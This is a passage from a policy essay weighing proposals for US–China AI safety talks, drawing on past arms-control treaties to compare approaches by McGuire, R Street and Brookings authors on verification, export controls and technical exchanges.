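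In this design, the large meeting puts little pressure on either president. The other leaders do not know what the presidents have offered each other, so they cannot blame either one for refusing an offer. That might make it easier for a president to make concessions, but he could also abandon them later without much embarrassment.

### Objections to a binding agreement

Before the presidents' May 2026 summit, McGuire wrote in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Beijing would not negotiate on AI safety in good faith. He cites Chinese military strategists who describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and who believe that concessions in arms talks contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. He also thinks any limit on China's AI would be impossible to verify. He considers the 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons sensible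 but doubts that either government would give up AI in any other military field.

McGuire wants the United States to hold narrow talks on safety while tightening export controls until its lead over China grows to 18 or 24 months. He argues that China would then be frightened enough to want limits on both sides, and would fear that superior American AI would catch it cheating. This might work, but it has two serious weaknesses. The pressure would confirm the Chinese strategists' view of arms control. And with a two-year lead, the United States would have much less reason to accept limits on itself, so it could become less interested in a deal just as China became willing to make one.

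China's record is also more mixed than McGuire suggests. It signed the test ban when its warheads were far behind America's, and nobody has confirmed a Chinese nuclear test since. But if he is right about Beijing's motives, moving the talks to a larger forum would not help, because China would still see accepting a limit as losing the contest.

R Street recommends talking to China without signing anything. It cites two treaties that hurt the countries that obeyed them. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleships until Japan pulled out in 1934 and built freely, leaving the other signatories with navies designed around the old limits. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and then secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history.

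The Soviet case is a strong warning, but its lesson may be narrower than R Street believes, because the biological weapons treaty had no inspections. The Chemical Weapons Convention did have them, and the United States and Russia destroyed their declared stocks under it. The naval treaty lasted more than a decade, and Japan left it openly. These examples therefore count more against limits on AI research, which inspectors would struggle to check, than against limits on large training runs. A government that followed R Street's advice could attend every forum and still refuse every agreement, which would spare it some of the blame for staying away.

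MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for Brookings, want technical experts from the US and Chinese governments to meet regularly and compare how they test models and prevent misuse, rather than negotiate. Neither government would adopt a safeguard only because the other had promised to. They think the 2024 nuclear statement already worked this way, because each government wanted human control for its own reasons and the two bargained only over when and how to announce it. Red lines and restrictions on releasing models might come up once trust had grown, but MacCarthy and Schonander don't want the talks to aim at a binding treaty or even shared norms. They think Chinese and American plans for wider bodies should proceed separately, if at all, and any global forum that grew out of the talks should have no power to regulate.

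Their approach makes the loss from joining very small and isolation almost irrelevant, because nobody asks either side to accept anything. Whether it would be enough depends on why developers take risks. If it is mainly because they don't know how to test or control their models, sharing methods could help a great deal. If they know the risks and continue because a competitor will not stop, as OpenAI's complaint about its September pause suggests, each side needs some assurance that the other will also hold back, which sharing methods cannot provide.
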